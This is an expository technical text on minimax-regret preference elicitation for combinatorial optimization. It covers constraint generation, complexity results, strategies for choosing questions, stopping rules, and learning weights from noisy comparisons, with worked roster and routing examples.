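In the first round ABC has no regret, since its only rival is itself. The witness B shows that ABC's regret could be 10. In the third round the bounds meet, so the solver never has to list the other two rivals. The procedure always ends, because each unfinished round adds a new rival and there are finitely many, but it may have to list them all first.

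In practice it ended long before that. Boutilier and colleagues ran it on 3.0 GHz PCs with CPLEX 9.0, a commercial integer-programming solver, and reported their results in 2006.

| Problem | Variables | Factor entries | Configurations | Rivals listed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car rental | 26 | 435 | 61,917,360,000 | 63 | 15 s |
| House purchase | 20 | 160 | 47,775,744 | 7 | 0.48 s |

They attribute the short lists largely to the structure of the utility functions, whose factors cover at most five variables in the first problem and three in the second. They also chose the intervals for these two runs by hand. On random problems, the method needed an average of 7 rivals with 10 variables and 47 with 30 variables, out of about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ possible. The running time still grew exponentially with the number of variables, but it fell exponentially as the intervals narrowed. The first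 calculation, before the decision-maker has answered any questions, is therefore usually the slowest.

A solver that has to reply quickly can stop early and return its current x with both bounds. The lower bound rises fastest at the beginning. In one car-rental run, the first 30 rivals took 8.9 seconds, while the full calculation used 57 rivals and took 24.62 seconds. Step 2 doesn't need an optimal x in every round, since any x that reveals a new violated constraint makes progress. After each answer from the decision-maker, the solver can start from the rivals it has already found, because the new problem is usually very similar to the old one.

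*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a regret bound for one feasible set does not generally transfer to another, whereas an accurate estimate of the weights does. So the solver has to recompute max regret when a dispatcher's stops change.

### When the answers are comparisons

The local terms depend on the intervals being independent. Suppose the decision-maker in the small example says that AB is at least as good as AC. This means that

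f₁(A and B) + f₂(B without C) ≥ f₁(A without B) + f₂(C without B).

None of the four intervals shrinks, because each entry can still take any value in its interval for some values of the others. Adding up local terms would therefore still give AB a regret of 7 against AC, although the decision-maker has just ruled out any regret from choosing AB over AC. The correct max regret of AB is now 6, against BC.

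When it looks for a witness, the solver has to choose the rival and the utilities together. The rival's value is then a sum of products, each multiplying an unknown utility U by a variable I that is 1 if the rival uses that entry and 0 otherwise. Integer-programming solvers work best with linear expressions, so Boutilier and colleagues replace each product with a new variable Y and require Y ≤ U and Y ≤ I times an upper bound on U. Because the solver is maximizing, it sets Y to U when I is 1, and Y has to be 0 when I is 0. This works if utilities are never negative, and a small change handles negative ones.

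The rest of the loop is the same, except that a witness is now a rival paired with a specific utility function. Each added constraint is therefore weaker. With intervals, adding a rival covers the worst utilities for every possible choice x, but here it covers only one utility function. In their survey *Min-max and min-max regret versions of combinatorial optimization problems*, Aissi, Bazgan and Vanderpooten compare the same two kinds of constraint for problems with interval costs. They prove that the first kind is always at least as strong, and report that it improves performance significantly. With comparisons, reusing old witnesses also needs more care. If a new answer rules out a witness's utility function, the solver can keep the rival but has to drop the constraint, which could otherwise push the lower bound too high.

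A similar method works if the solver has a probability distribution over the weights. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, draw a sample of weights and define the regret of x against a rival as the average, over the sample, of how much better the rival is, counting zero when it is worse. They then look for the solution whose largest regret against any rival is smallest. Each sampled weight adds a yes-or-no variable to the program. They test the method on knapsack problems (choosing items within a budget) with about 2⁹⁹ feasible solutions. Their earlier method had to list every solution, and they tested it on sets of 100. Because the new method's measure compares x with a single rival across all the weights, it can understate the expected loss compared with having the best solution for each weight.

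### What uncertainty costs in theory

Finding a shortest path or a minimum spanning tree (the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network) is easy when the link costs are known. If each link's cost can be anywhere in its own interval, finding the path or tree with the smallest maximum regret is strongly NP-hard, according to the survey by Aissi and colleagues.

Finding the max regret of a single path is still easy. Its worst case sets the links on the path to their highest costs and all the others to their lowest, and one ordinary shortest-path calculation then finds the best alternative. Choosing among all the paths is hard because each has a different worst case. Maximin avoids this difficulty because every path's cost is highest when all the links are at their highest costs, so one ordinary calculation at those costs is enough. As with the rosters, though, the path it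 chooses can have a much larger max regret than necessary.

| Ordinary problem | With known costs | Minimax regret with interval costs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum cut of a network | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Shortest path, spanning tree, assignment | polynomial time | strongly NP-hard |
| Knapsack, travelling salesman, Steiner tree | NP-hard | complete for Σ₂ᵖ |

*Linear Objective Problems* (Grüne, Orlin and Wulf, 2026) proves the result in the last row with a general theorem that also covers more than 50 other problems. Researchers previously needed a separate proof for each problem. Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Solving a problem in NP means deciding whether some solution passes a quick test. Solving a minimax regret problem means deciding whether there is a solution that no rival beats by more than a given amount under any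 admissible costs, and for a knapsack, even testing one candidate is NP-hard.

For assignment and shortest-path problems, the whole problem can be given to a solver in one piece. The max regret of x is its cost at the upper bounds minus the cost of the best rival in x's worst case. That rival can be found with a linear program, which has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. Replacing the rival's problem with its dual turns the two nested problems into one ordinary integer program of moderate size. For the problems in the last row, Grüne and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions about complexity, no efficiently computable integer program of polynomial size exists. They conclude that exact methods for these problems cannot avoid formulations of exponential size, such as the one behind constraint generation.

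Their theorem also covers the satisfiability problem with a linear objective, which is a special case of the problem Boutilier and colleagues solve. So the 15-second car-rental result depends on favourable structure, and some problems of that size will take far longer. Boutilier and colleagues also describe a single program that replaces the loop, but it stays small only if the constraints and factors overlap in a simple pattern, and they found that constraint generation was usually much faster.

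Unknown weights are a milder form of uncertainty than a separate interval for every link. When the objective is a weighted sum, any solution's maximum regret occurs at a corner of the set of admissible weights, as it did for the rosters at w = 0 or w = 1. So the solver only has to consider a short list of cost scenarios, one for each corner. Aissi and colleagues report that, for a fixed number of scenarios, shortest path and spanning tree are still NP-hard, but polynomial-time algorithms can get as close to the minimax regret as desired. Some scheduling problems stay easy even with intervals. One is minimizing the largest weighted tardiness on a single machine when the uncertain numbers are the jobs' weights.

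### The midpoint rule

When each cost is known only as an interval, a simple shortcut is to set it to the interval's midpoint and solve the ordinary problem. The resulting solution's maximum regret is at most twice the smallest possible. Aissi and colleagues credit this to Kasperski and Zieliński.

A short proof reflects each cost about the midpoint of its interval. Let M be the solution that the rule picks and A the one with the smallest max regret. For any admissible costs c, let c′ be the reflected costs, which are also admissible. The average of c and c′ is the midpoint costs, under which M costs no more than A. So if M costs more than A by some amount under c, it must cost less than A by at least that amount under c′. That amount is therefore at most A's max regret. M's regret under c is A's regret under c plus the extra cost of M over A. Both terms are at most A's max regret, so M's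 regret is at most twice A's max regret.

The factor of 2 can't be improved in general. Suppose two routes each cost between 0 and 2, and a third costs exactly 1.01. The midpoints are 1, 1 and 1.01, so the rule takes one of the first two routes, with a max regret of 2. The third has a max regret of 1.01.

The rule also works for interval utilities. In the small example, the midpoint values are 16 for ABC, 18 for AB, 12.5 for AC, 13.5 for BC and 15.5 for B, so the rule picks AB, which happens to be the minimax-regret choice. Without the table of regrets, the solver could calculate AB's max regret of 7 in one more step and conclude that no solution has a max regret below 3.5. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data* (2016) describes instance-dependent lower bounds that can show that a midpoint solution is closer to the best than the general factor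 of 2 suggests.

The proof requires the mirror image of every admissible objective to be admissible too. This holds for independent intervals and for a single unknown weight between two limits. It fails for three weights that add up to 1, whose possible values form a triangle, and it can fail after a comparison cuts off part of a symmetric set. The guarantee also fails when the solver must fix part of the solution before the costs are known and complete it afterwards, as *Combinatorial two-stage minmax regret problems under interval uncertainty* (2020) shows with a small shortest-path example.

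Klasing, Mömke and Naquin (2026), in *A Reusable Framework for Robust Approximation Algorithms in the Interval Uncertainty Model*, say the rule is practical only for problems that can be solved in polynomial time. This is true in worst-case theory, but a scheduler that routinely solves its NP-hard problem to optimality can also use the rule. For problems that can't be solved exactly in practice, they look for a solution whose total cost is at most α times the optimum plus β times the minimax regret, for every admissible set of costs. Earlier work had achieved this for only two NP-hard problems, travelling salesman and Steiner tree. They add weighted set cover, where the task is to cover a collection of elements with the cheapest sets. The guarantee is very loose. For sets of up to three elements, their formulas give an α of about 102 and a β of about 18, before multiplying by unspecified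 constants.

### Searching while the weights are partly known

Path search can use the admissible weights while it is still building solutions. The multiobjective version of A\* keeps every partial route that no other route to the same junction matches or beats on all criteria. Benabbou and Perny add two rules that discard more partial routes.

Their first rule compares partial routes to the same junction. In the six-path graph, the three partial routes to one junction have costs in time and money of (5, 6), (8, 2) and (3, 7). The solver can discard (5, 6) because another route has a lower overall cost at every weight w on time. Route (8, 2) does when w is below 4/7, and (3, 7) does when w is above 1/3. This is safe because any continuation adds the same cost to all three routes, so the differences between them don't change.

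The second rule compares a partial route with finished ones. Another partial route in the graph has a cost of (4, 7) so far, and an optimistic estimate of its remaining cost is (2, 0). Its total cost will therefore be at least (6, 7), which is worse than the finished route's (5, 4) under any weights.

With more criteria, the solver cannot simply inspect ranges of w, but it can make the same check with a small linear program. The program finds the admissible weights at which the partial route compares best with its rivals. If the route loses even at those weights, it loses at all admissible weights. For (5, 6), the best case is w = 0.5, where the route costs 5.5 and both rivals cost 5. A solver that will accept a final regret of up to δ discards a route only if it always loses by more than δ, so with δ = 1 it would keep (5, 6). A larger δ makes these rules discard fewer routes, but it also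 lets the solver stop asking questions sooner.

These rules assume that the solver will keep asking questions until regret falls below δ. If it can't ask any, they may discard the solution with the smallest max regret. Suppose the route (5, 4) is closed. The smallest max regret is then 5, and only (4, 7) and (6, 6) attain it. Neither is optimal at any weight, so with δ = 0 the rules would discard both and leave routes with max regrets of 6 and 8. To find the minimax-regret route without further questions, a solver should discard only routes that another route matches or beats on every criterion. Aissi and colleagues prove that when every link has its own independent interval, the minimax-regret solution is always optimal for some admissible costs, so this problem does not arise.

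The two versions of this search that Benabbou and Perny timed differ in when they query the decision-maker. One does so whenever the solver must choose which partial route to extend next. The other does so only when a newly finished route leaves the regret among finished routes above the tolerance. The results are averages over 30 runs with simulated decision-makers.

| Method | 5 criteria, 200 nodes | 3 criteria, 500 nodes |
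|---|---|---|
| Search first, then ask | 192.7 min, 23.5 questions | 28.8 min, 11.5 questions |
| Ask which route to extend | 2.2 min, 28.1 questions | 5.8 min, 10.6 questions |
| Ask about finished routes only | 603.2 min, 13.1 questions | 154.4 min, 8.3 questions |

Asking early saves a great deal of computing time, because each answer rules out some weights, and therefore some routes. With five criteria, asking early took two minutes and 28 questions, whereas waiting for finished routes took ten hours and 13 questions. For a person waiting at a screen, asking early is clearly better. But the early questions may be harder to answer, because they compare estimated costs that may not belong to any real route, while a finished route can be shown on a map. The simulated decision-makers also answered every question correctly, and a wrong answer early in the search could remove the best route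 for good.

The first rule also depends on the overall cost being a weighted sum. Suppose instead that the overall cost is the larger of the two costs. A partial route with costs (0, 4) is then better than one with (5, 0), but if both continue with (0, 4), the totals are (0, 8) and (5, 4), and the second is better. Discarding (5, 0) at the junction would therefore have been a mistake. *Combining Preference Elicitation and Search in Multiobjective State-Space Graphs*, by Benabbou and Perny, extends the approach of asking during the search to some non-linear objectives, including the Choquet integral, a kind of weighted average that allows criteria to interact.

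## Choosing which question to ask and when to stop

A question is worth asking only if some answer could change the solution or improve its guarantee. Many questions can do neither. In the small example with two factors, the value of having neither B nor C could be anywhere from 0 to 5, but the constraints require at least one of them, so learning the exact value would not help.

### Types of question

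| Type | Example | What the solver learns | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | Is having B without C worth more than 5? | A tighter limit on one factor entry | Put a number on part of a solution |
| Standard gamble | Roster B for certain, or a 60% chance of the best roster and a 40% chance of the worst? | A limit on one utility | Weigh up probabilities |
| Comparison | Roster A or roster C? | One linear constraint on the weights | Compare two complete solutions |
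| Choice from a set of k | Which of these five rosters? | k − 1 linear constraints | Study k complete solutions |
| Missing soft-constraint value | How acceptable is this nurse on this shift, from 0 to 1? | The exact value | Give an exact number |

The standard gamble uses a scale where the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. A 60% chance of the best outcome is worth 0.6, so anyone who prefers roster B for certain to that gamble must value B at more than 0.6. Boutilier and colleagues point out that any bound question can take this form, so the person compares two options, which is easier than judging a number. If the utilities are amounts of money, the solver can ask whether the person would pay more than a given sum. When someone can't decide, Boutilier and colleagues suggest recording that the two options are close in value.

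Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, describe questions about gambles as difficult to answer. People may also misjudge the probabilities. Someone who treats a 90% chance as 70% will turn down the gamble for a sure outcome worth 0.8, and the solver will wrongly infer that the outcome is worth more than 0.9. Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, design questions that estimate this distortion together with the utilities, but choosing them requires solving a series of mixed-integer programs. For rosters or routes, comparing real solutions seems safer, provided they don't differ in too many ways.

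### Halving the largest gap

The simplest strategy for bound questions is to find the factor entry with the widest interval and ask whether its value lies above the midpoint. Either answer halves the interval. Boutilier and colleagues prove that the minimax regret is at most ε after

n log₂(m/ε)

questions. Here n is the number of entries in all the factors, m is the sum of the widest interval in each factor, and ε is the regret that the decision-maker is willing to accept.

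The proof first shows that minimax regret can't exceed m. One solution has the highest utility when every entry is at its upper bound. No rival can be worth more than that, so this solution's regret is at most the difference between its own highest and lowest possible values, which is at most m. Every n questions then cut m at least in half. In the small example, n is 8 and m is 8 + 10 = 18, so about 33 questions guarantee a regret of at most 1. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues state in *Regret-based Utility Elicitation in Constraint-based Decision Problems* that no strategy can reduce regret faster in the worst case.

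*Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (Chen, Liu and Xu, 2026) applies a similar idea to an unknown curve, such as the value of different amounts of money. The method finds the amount whose possible utilities span the widest range, then sets a gamble to halve that range. Suppose that $0 has utility 0, $1,000 has utility 1, each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, and the curve is never more than twice as steep as a straight line between those points. The range is widest at $500, whose utility could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so the first question is whether the person prefers $500 for certain or a 75% chance of $1,000.

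Chen and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions, the set of possible curves shrinks to the true one. They say that no such guarantee exists for the usual methods, which pick the amount at random. In their simulations, their method narrowed the set much faster than both the usual methods and a polyhedral method, which chooses each question to cut the set of possible utilities. Chen and colleagues' method suits an objective with an unknown curve, where a list of weights isn't enough. But it is designed to learn the whole curve, and a solver may need only the part that its feasible solutions can reach.

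### Asking about the current solution

Halving the largest gap ignores which solutions are feasible. Boutilier and colleagues' current-solution strategy instead queries the factor entry with the widest interval among those used by the minimax-regret solution or its witness. If the answer raises a lower bound for the solution or lowers an upper bound for the witness, the regret between them falls. Otherwise, that regret stays the same, though the minimax regret may still fall.

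The optimistic-pessimistic strategy finds the solution with the highest possible utility and the one with the highest guaranteed utility, then queries the entry with the widest interval in either solution. This takes two ordinary optimizations, one with every entry at its upper bound and one with every entry at its lower bound, and avoids computing regret.

In the small example, the solver's first question under all three strategies is whether having B without C is worth more than 5. If it is, the max regret of AB falls from 7 to 2. If it isn't, AB's max regret is still 7, but ABC's is now 5, so the solver switches to ABC. After a "yes", a solver that halves the largest gap asks about having neither B nor C by its fourth question. Under the other two strategies, the solver never asks about this, because no feasible solution uses that entry.

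Boutilier and colleagues tested these strategies on the car-rental problem with 45 simulated users, who answered every question correctly. Minimax regret started at about 18% of the best solution's utility. The current-solution strategy reduced it to under 2% after 80 questions and to almost zero after 160. Choosing each question took 83 seconds on average. Limiting this to five seconds, which made the regret calculation approximate, barely affected the quality of the questions. The optimistic-pessimistic strategy did almost as well and took 0.1 seconds per question, not counting the occasional check on whether to stop. The strategy of halving the largest gap did much worse.

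The paper gives this utility model 150 parameters, although it earlier lists 435 for the same problem. With 150 parameters, the strategy of halving the largest gap would need about 475 questions to guarantee a ninefold reduction in m, while the current-solution strategy reduced regret ninefold with 80. On the house-purchase problem, the two better strategies each reduced regret from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions.

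Boutilier and colleagues accept that 160 questions may be too many for ordinary consumer choices but consider that number reasonable for high-stakes ones. A dispatcher planning tomorrow's routes would probably give up well before the eightieth question. The optimistic-pessimistic strategy is the obvious one to try first because it needs only the existing solver.

For comparison questions, the current-solution strategy asks the person to choose between the minimax-regret solution and its witness. If the person prefers the minimax-regret solution, the regret between the two drops to zero. Boutilier and colleagues expected this strategy to work well but did not test it. Viappiani and Boutilier later tested it on a database of 187 rental homes and found that the pair it chose at each step was nearly as good as the best possible pair. The strategy took 0.69 seconds to choose a pair, compared with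 37.52 seconds for the exact method.

### The value of a question

If the solver has a probability distribution over the weights, it can calculate what an answer is worth. Viappiani and Boutilier define the value of a question q as

Σᵣ P(r) maxₓ E[u(x; w) | r] − maxₓ E[u(x; w)],

where r ranges over the possible answers. The first term is the expected utility if the solver hears the answer and then chooses. The second is the expected utility if it chooses now.

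The three rosters from earlier have utilities of 1 + 11w for A, 3 + 6w for B and 5 for C, with w uniform between 0 and 1. If the solver asks nothing, its best choice is A, which is worth 6.5 on average. If it asks "A or C?", the manager will choose A when 1 + 11w > 5, that is, when w > 4/11.

- The manager chooses A with probability 7/11. The average of w is then 15/22, and A is the best choice, worth 8.5.
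- The manager chooses C with probability 4/11. C is then the best choice, worth 5.

The expected utility is therefore (7/11 × 8.5) + (4/11 × 5) = 7.227, so the question is worth 0.727. If the solver knew w exactly, its expected utility would be 7.233, so this one question provides 99% of the gain from knowing the weights.

The question also cuts the minimax regret from 3 to 2/11. After either answer, the solver's regret is largest at w = 4/11, where A and C are both worth 5 and B is worth 2/11 more.

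Asking whether w exceeds 0.5 halves the interval for w but is less useful. If the answer is yes, A is certainly the best roster. If the answer is no, the solver chooses C, although A is still the best roster for any w between 0.4 and 0.5. The expected utility is 7.125, and the minimax regret can still be 1.5.

With maximin, no question about the rosters has any value in the worst case. Roster C guarantees 5, and if w is 0, no roster is worth more than 5. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) shows that this always happens when the possible solutions and the possible utility functions both form convex sets, meaning that any mixture of two members is also in the set. Under maximin, there could therefore be no worst-case benefit to asking anything, however little the solver knows. This is another reason to prefer regret for choosing questions, even if the decision-maker wants a guaranteed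 minimum in the end.

### A good shortlist is also a good question

The solver could give the manager a shortlist of two rosters and let the manager make the final choice, instead of asking a question and then choosing a roster itself. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that if people choose correctly, the best shortlist of a given size is also the best choice question of that size, for both expected utility and minimax regret. This is true even though a shortlist has to contain something the manager will be happy with, while a question only has to be informative.

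| Pair | Expected utility as a question | Expected utility as a shortlist | Largest regret as a question | Largest regret as a shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A, C** | **7.227** | **7.227** | **0.18** | **0.18** |
| A, B | 7.220 | 6.90 | 0.40 | 2 |
| B, C | 7.222 | 6.33 | 0.33 | 3 |

Asking the manager to compare two rosters is worth at least as much as offering the same two as a shortlist, because the solver can always return the one the manager picks. Sometimes it can do better by returning a different roster, such as A when the manager prefers B to C, because A then has the highest expected utility.

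The other half of the proof shows that no question can be worth more than the best shortlist. The solver turns a question into a shortlist by replacing each option with the best solution given that the manager picked that option. For "B or C?", it replaces B with A and keeps C, so the shortlist is A and C. A manager who chooses freely from this list does at least as well as one who answers the question and receives the item the solver then selects, so the shortlist is worth at least as much as the question.

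Finding the best shortlist is easier than finding the best question directly, because the solver doesn't need to work out its best response to every answer. The replacement step also gives a fast way to improve any question. Since the best question can always consist of feasible solutions, the solver doesn't need to ask about hypothetical ones.

The best pair may leave out solutions that look good individually. A and B have the two highest expected utilities, and B has the smallest max regret, but the best pair is A and C. Under the current-solution strategy, the question would be "B or A?", because A is B's witness, and this could leave a regret of 0.40. In the first 35 rounds of Viappiani and Boutilier's tests on rental homes, showing the three homes with the smallest individual max regrets reduced minimax regret no faster than showing random homes.

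The theorem applies to a single question followed by a decision. If the solver can ask several questions, planning the whole sequence generally works better, but Viappiani and Boutilier consider this impractical for all but trivial problems.

### Missing preferences in soft constraints

Gelain and colleagues ask questions during branch and bound on fuzzy constraints, which score a solution by its lowest preference. The solver first runs with every missing value set to 0. It then searches with the missing values set to 1, discards any branch that can't beat the best solution so far, and asks for missing values when a branch survives. It stops when it has a necessarily optimal solution.

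They compare 16 versions of this method, which differ in three respects:

- The solver can ask each time it assigns a variable, each time it completes an assignment, or only after a full search.
- It can ask for every missing value in the assignment, or only for the lowest.
- It can choose which values to try first, or let the person suggest them.

The solver needs to ask only for the lowest missing value, because no other missing value can affect the result. Suppose the best solution so far has a preference of 0.5 and a new assignment has three missing values. If the person replies that the lowest is 0.3, the solver can reject the assignment, but the person has to consider all three values to give that number. Gelain and colleagues therefore report both the share of missing values that the person states and the "user effort", which counts every missing value the person has to consider.

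The experiments used random problems with ten variables and five values for each, with results averaged over 100 problems per setting. The best version without suggestions from the person asks for the lowest missing value each time it completes an assignment. It never needed more than about 10% of the missing values, while a baseline that asked for random values needed nearly all of them. However, the person had to consider many more preferences than it asked for, up to 60% of them when all were missing at the start.

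Letting the person suggest values for the variables can help. When the person chose each value using only the preferences for that variable, both measures improved. When the person also considered the variables already assigned, the solver needed less than 5% of the missing values, but user effort was no better than without suggestions.

Asking only after a full search has a theoretical advantage, since the solver then never asks about a solution that could not be optimal. In the experiments, it usually did worse than asking at each complete assignment, possibly because a full search with missing values set to 1 favours solutions about which little is known.

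With a weighted sum, every missing value in a solution counts towards its total, so asking for the lowest value would not be enough. The solver would have to ask for more of the missing values or accept some regret.

### When to stop

Suppose the time and effort of answering each question reduce the decision-maker's utility by c. If the solver would decide after one more question, it should ask the most valuable question only if that question is worth more than c. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) also suggests using the value of a question to decide when to stop. With c = 0.5, the solver should ask "A or C?", which is worth 0.727, and then stop, because after either answer even complete knowledge of w would be worth less than 0.01.

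This rule can stop too early because it looks only one question ahead. Suppose a courier's standard service is worth 5 to a customer. A premium service is worth 9 if the customer wants both evening delivery and assembly, and nothing otherwise. The customer wants each with probability 1/2, independently. Asking about either feature alone is worth nothing, because even after a "yes" the premium service is worth only 4.5 on average, less than the standard service's 5. But asking about both is worth 1/4 × (9 − 5) = 1. The courier can skip the second question after a "no", so it asks 1.5 questions on average, and asking is worthwhile if c is below 2/3.

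A safer test uses the fact that no series of questions can be worth more than complete knowledge of the objective. The value of complete knowledge equals the expected regret of the solution the solver would choose now. That expected regret can't exceed the minimax regret, because the solver could instead choose the minimax-regret solution, whose expected regret is at most its maximum regret. So if the minimax regret is at most c, the solver can stop, whatever the probabilities.

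However, a minimax regret above c does not prove that another question is worthwhile. For the rosters, minimax regret starts at 3, but complete knowledge of w is worth only 0.733 on average. If c is 1, a solver that waits for minimax regret to fall below c will ask a question that costs more than it could be worth on average. Boutilier and colleagues mention three possible stopping points: when regret reaches zero, when it reaches an acceptable level chosen in advance, and when the cost of asking outweighs any further improvement.

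Waiting for zero regret also means asking questions after the solver has found the best solution. With three rental homes per question, Viappiani and Boutilier's methods reached the optimal recommendation after about 25 questions but needed about 35 to prove it was optimal. With five homes per question, the figures were about 10 and 20. The solver cannot detect that its recommendation is optimal until the proof is complete, but the person may recognize a good solution and stop earlier.

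The burden of answering a question is hard to measure and probably grows as more questions are asked. Chen and colleagues warn that too many questions can make the answers less reliable. In user studies by Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, people did not want to put in extra effort that seemed unnecessary. It therefore makes sense to show the current solution and its max regret after each answer, so that the person can decide whether to continue.

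These stopping tests all depend on the answers being right. Bourdache and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with a deterministic one, which treats each answer as certain. The deterministic method used fewer questions, but its recommendations never scored above 0.94, where 1 is the best solution. From the sixth question on, the Bayesian method scored at least 0.95 in three quarters of the test problems.

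## Learning an objective from noisy answers, corrections and past decisions

People misread rosters, click the wrong button and change their minds. A solver that treats every answer as a hard constraint on the weights cannot recover from these. Other methods can, and some learn from things people already do, such as correcting a proposed schedule.

### What one wrong answer does

In the roster example, A is worth 1 + 11w, B is worth 3 + 6w and C is worth 5. Suppose the manager's true w is 0.45, so A is the best roster at 5.95 and B is worth 5.7. The solver offers a choice between A and C, and the manager misreads the rosters and picks C. The solver then rules out every w above 4/11, including the true value. It next offers B or C, and the manager correctly picks B, so w must be at least 1/3. B is the best roster everywhere between 1/3 and 4/11, so the solver returns it with a max regret of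 zero, although the true regret is 0.25.

More questions will not reveal the mistake, because the solver has already inferred that B is better than A and will not query that pair. If the manager volunteered that A is better, no value of w would fit all three answers. This would show that one of them was wrong, but not which.

Some recent methods still assume perfect answers. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) states this assumption explicitly, and *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* uses error-free comparisons to study how many questions its algorithms need. The assumption is reasonable for theory but risky with real people. In the tests by Bourdache and colleagues where hard constraints did worse than Bayesian updating, the simulated users answered wrongly 24% of the time.

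### Modelling the mistakes

Bayesian updating makes the weights that conflict with an answer less likely without excluding them. If w is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that A is better than C is 7/11, or 64%. Suppose the manager answers one question in ten wrongly. After the answer "C", the probability that A is better falls to 16%. If the solver asks again and the manager says "A", the probability returns to 64%, and a second "A" raises it to 94%. These figures assume that the mistakes are independent, but a manager who has misunderstood a column heading will give the same wrong answer every time.

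People probably make more mistakes when two options are close in utility. Bourdache and colleagues therefore add a normally distributed error to the utility difference, and the simulated person answers according to the result. With several weights, the updated distribution has no convenient formula, so they approximate it by sampling. Their method took about four seconds between questions on the knapsack problems.

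The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, has the same property and is easier to compute. The probability that someone picks x over x′ is

P(x over x′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(x′))).

At w = 0.45, the manager would pick A over C 72% of the time and A over B 56% of the time. Multiplying all the utilities by ten would leave the same roster best, but the manager would almost never pick C over A. In this model, the ratio of the weights represents what someone wants, and their overall size represents how consistently that person answers.

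### One weight update, with numbers

A simpler approach keeps a single estimate of the weights and adjusts it after each answer. Defresne and colleagues show that three common rules have the same form:

new w = w + η α Δ.

Here Δ is the list of sub-objectives of the chosen solution minus that of the rejected one, η is a fixed step size, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the rule.

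Suppose the current weights on savings and wishes are (0.5, 0.5), so the solver scores A at 6.5 and C at 5. The manager picks C, so Δ = (5, 5) − (12, 1) = (−7, 4). With η = 0.05 and α = 1, the new weights are (0.5 − 0.35, 0.5 + 0.2) = (0.15, 0.70).

| Rule | α if the manager picks C | New weights | α if the manager picks A | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured perceptron | 1 | (0.15, 0.70) | 0 | (0.50, 0.50) |
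| Preference perceptron | 1 | (0.15, 0.70) | 1 | (0.85, 0.30) |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.82 | (0.21, 0.66) | 0.18 | (0.56, 0.46) |

The structured perceptron changes the weights only when it predicts the wrong choice. The preference perceptron always takes a full step, even when it predicted the answer correctly. The maximum-likelihood rule follows from the Bradley-Terry model. Its step size α is the probability that the model gave to the option the manager rejected, so an unlikely answer changes the weights more than a likely one.

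Under each of these rules, later answers can correct a mistake. If the manager later picks A over C, the preference perceptron returns to exactly (0.5, 0.5), and the maximum-likelihood rule returns to about (0.48, 0.51). In exchange, the solver loses its guaranteed limit on regret. The updates also depend on the units of the scores. The weight on savings moves further than the weight on wishes only because the savings scores differ by 7 and the wishes scores by 4.

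### Building the solutions to compare

A route planner has to build the routes that a person compares, because it starts from constraints and has no catalogue to pick from, as a camera recommender does. This approach is called constructive preference elicitation. In each round, the solver builds two solutions, the person picks one, and the solver updates the weights. At the end, it optimizes the learned objective, possibly for a new set of stops.

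An earlier method of this kind, the Choice Perceptron, runs the solver twice per question. The first solution is the best under the current weights. The second combines a high value with a large difference from the first, though the difference matters less in later questions. If the problem is hard to solve, the person may wait a long time between questions.

Defresne and colleagues avoid this by preparing 10,000 random solutions in advance. These are relaxed solutions, which may break some constraints but still make sense to compare. In their routing problem, for example, a relaxed route may collect less than the required minimum of prizes. The method has four steps:

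1. Group the prepared solutions by their sub-objectives.
2. Keep 25 estimates of the weights, each with a different random starting point. Where the 25 disagree about a solution's value, the solver is uncertain about it.
3. Pick two groups at random and take from each the solution with the best combination of high average value and high disagreement. Disagreement counts most in the early questions.
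4. After each answer, refit all 25 estimates to every answer so far, using maximum likelihood. After the last answer, average them and run the real solver.

They tested it on configuring a PC from seven components, with price also considered. This task has about 60,000 valid configurations. They skipped the grouping step here because yes-or-no features leave too many configurations equally far apart.

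Each of the 20 simulated users had randomly drawn weights and answered 100 questions, with errors and occasional indifference. Regret is a percentage of the best solution's utility, and a user is satisfied if they would be indifferent between the recommendation and the true optimum.

| Method | Regret | Questions to reach 10% regret | Satisfied users | Time to choose a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
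| Set-wise max-margin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% | 1.9 s |
| Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% | 0.54 s |
| Prepared pool and ensemble | 2.2% | 50 | 80% | 0.004 s |

The new method needed almost as many questions as the Choice Perceptron here, but its final solutions were much better. Used alone, each of its two main changes gave a higher regret than the Choice Perceptron's 6.6%. The new questions with the old update gave 7.7%, and the old questions with the new update gave 8.6%.

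On routes with 10 stops, the method needed 20 questions to reach 10% regret, while the Choice Perceptron needed 66. The method's final regret was 0.5%, compared with 2.7% for the Choice Perceptron. Without grouping, nearly all the pairs were too similar and the method's regret rose to 13.5%. With 100 stops, the Choice Perceptron exceeded its limit of 300 seconds per question, while the method took 0.05 seconds per question after up to 20 minutes of preparation.

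These tests give the method an advantage because the simulated users had linear utilities and answered according to a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which is also the model the method fits.

### A test with real people

In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to explaining why a Sudoku cell must hold a certain number. The shortest explanation isn't always the clearest. For example, they consider an explanation that uses eight known cells and one rule easier to follow than one that uses four known cells and three rules. The sub-objectives count the different kinds of cells and rules in an explanation.

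The Choice Perceptron often asked users to compare two explanations when one was at least as good as the other on every criterion, so the answer gave it no new information. MACHOP requires the second explanation to be better on at least one criterion. It also favours differences on criteria that seem important or that it has rarely tested, and it rescales the criteria for each pair. With simulated users who gave a wrong label 10% of the time, MACHOP cut the average relative regret on Sudoku from 2.0 to 0.4.

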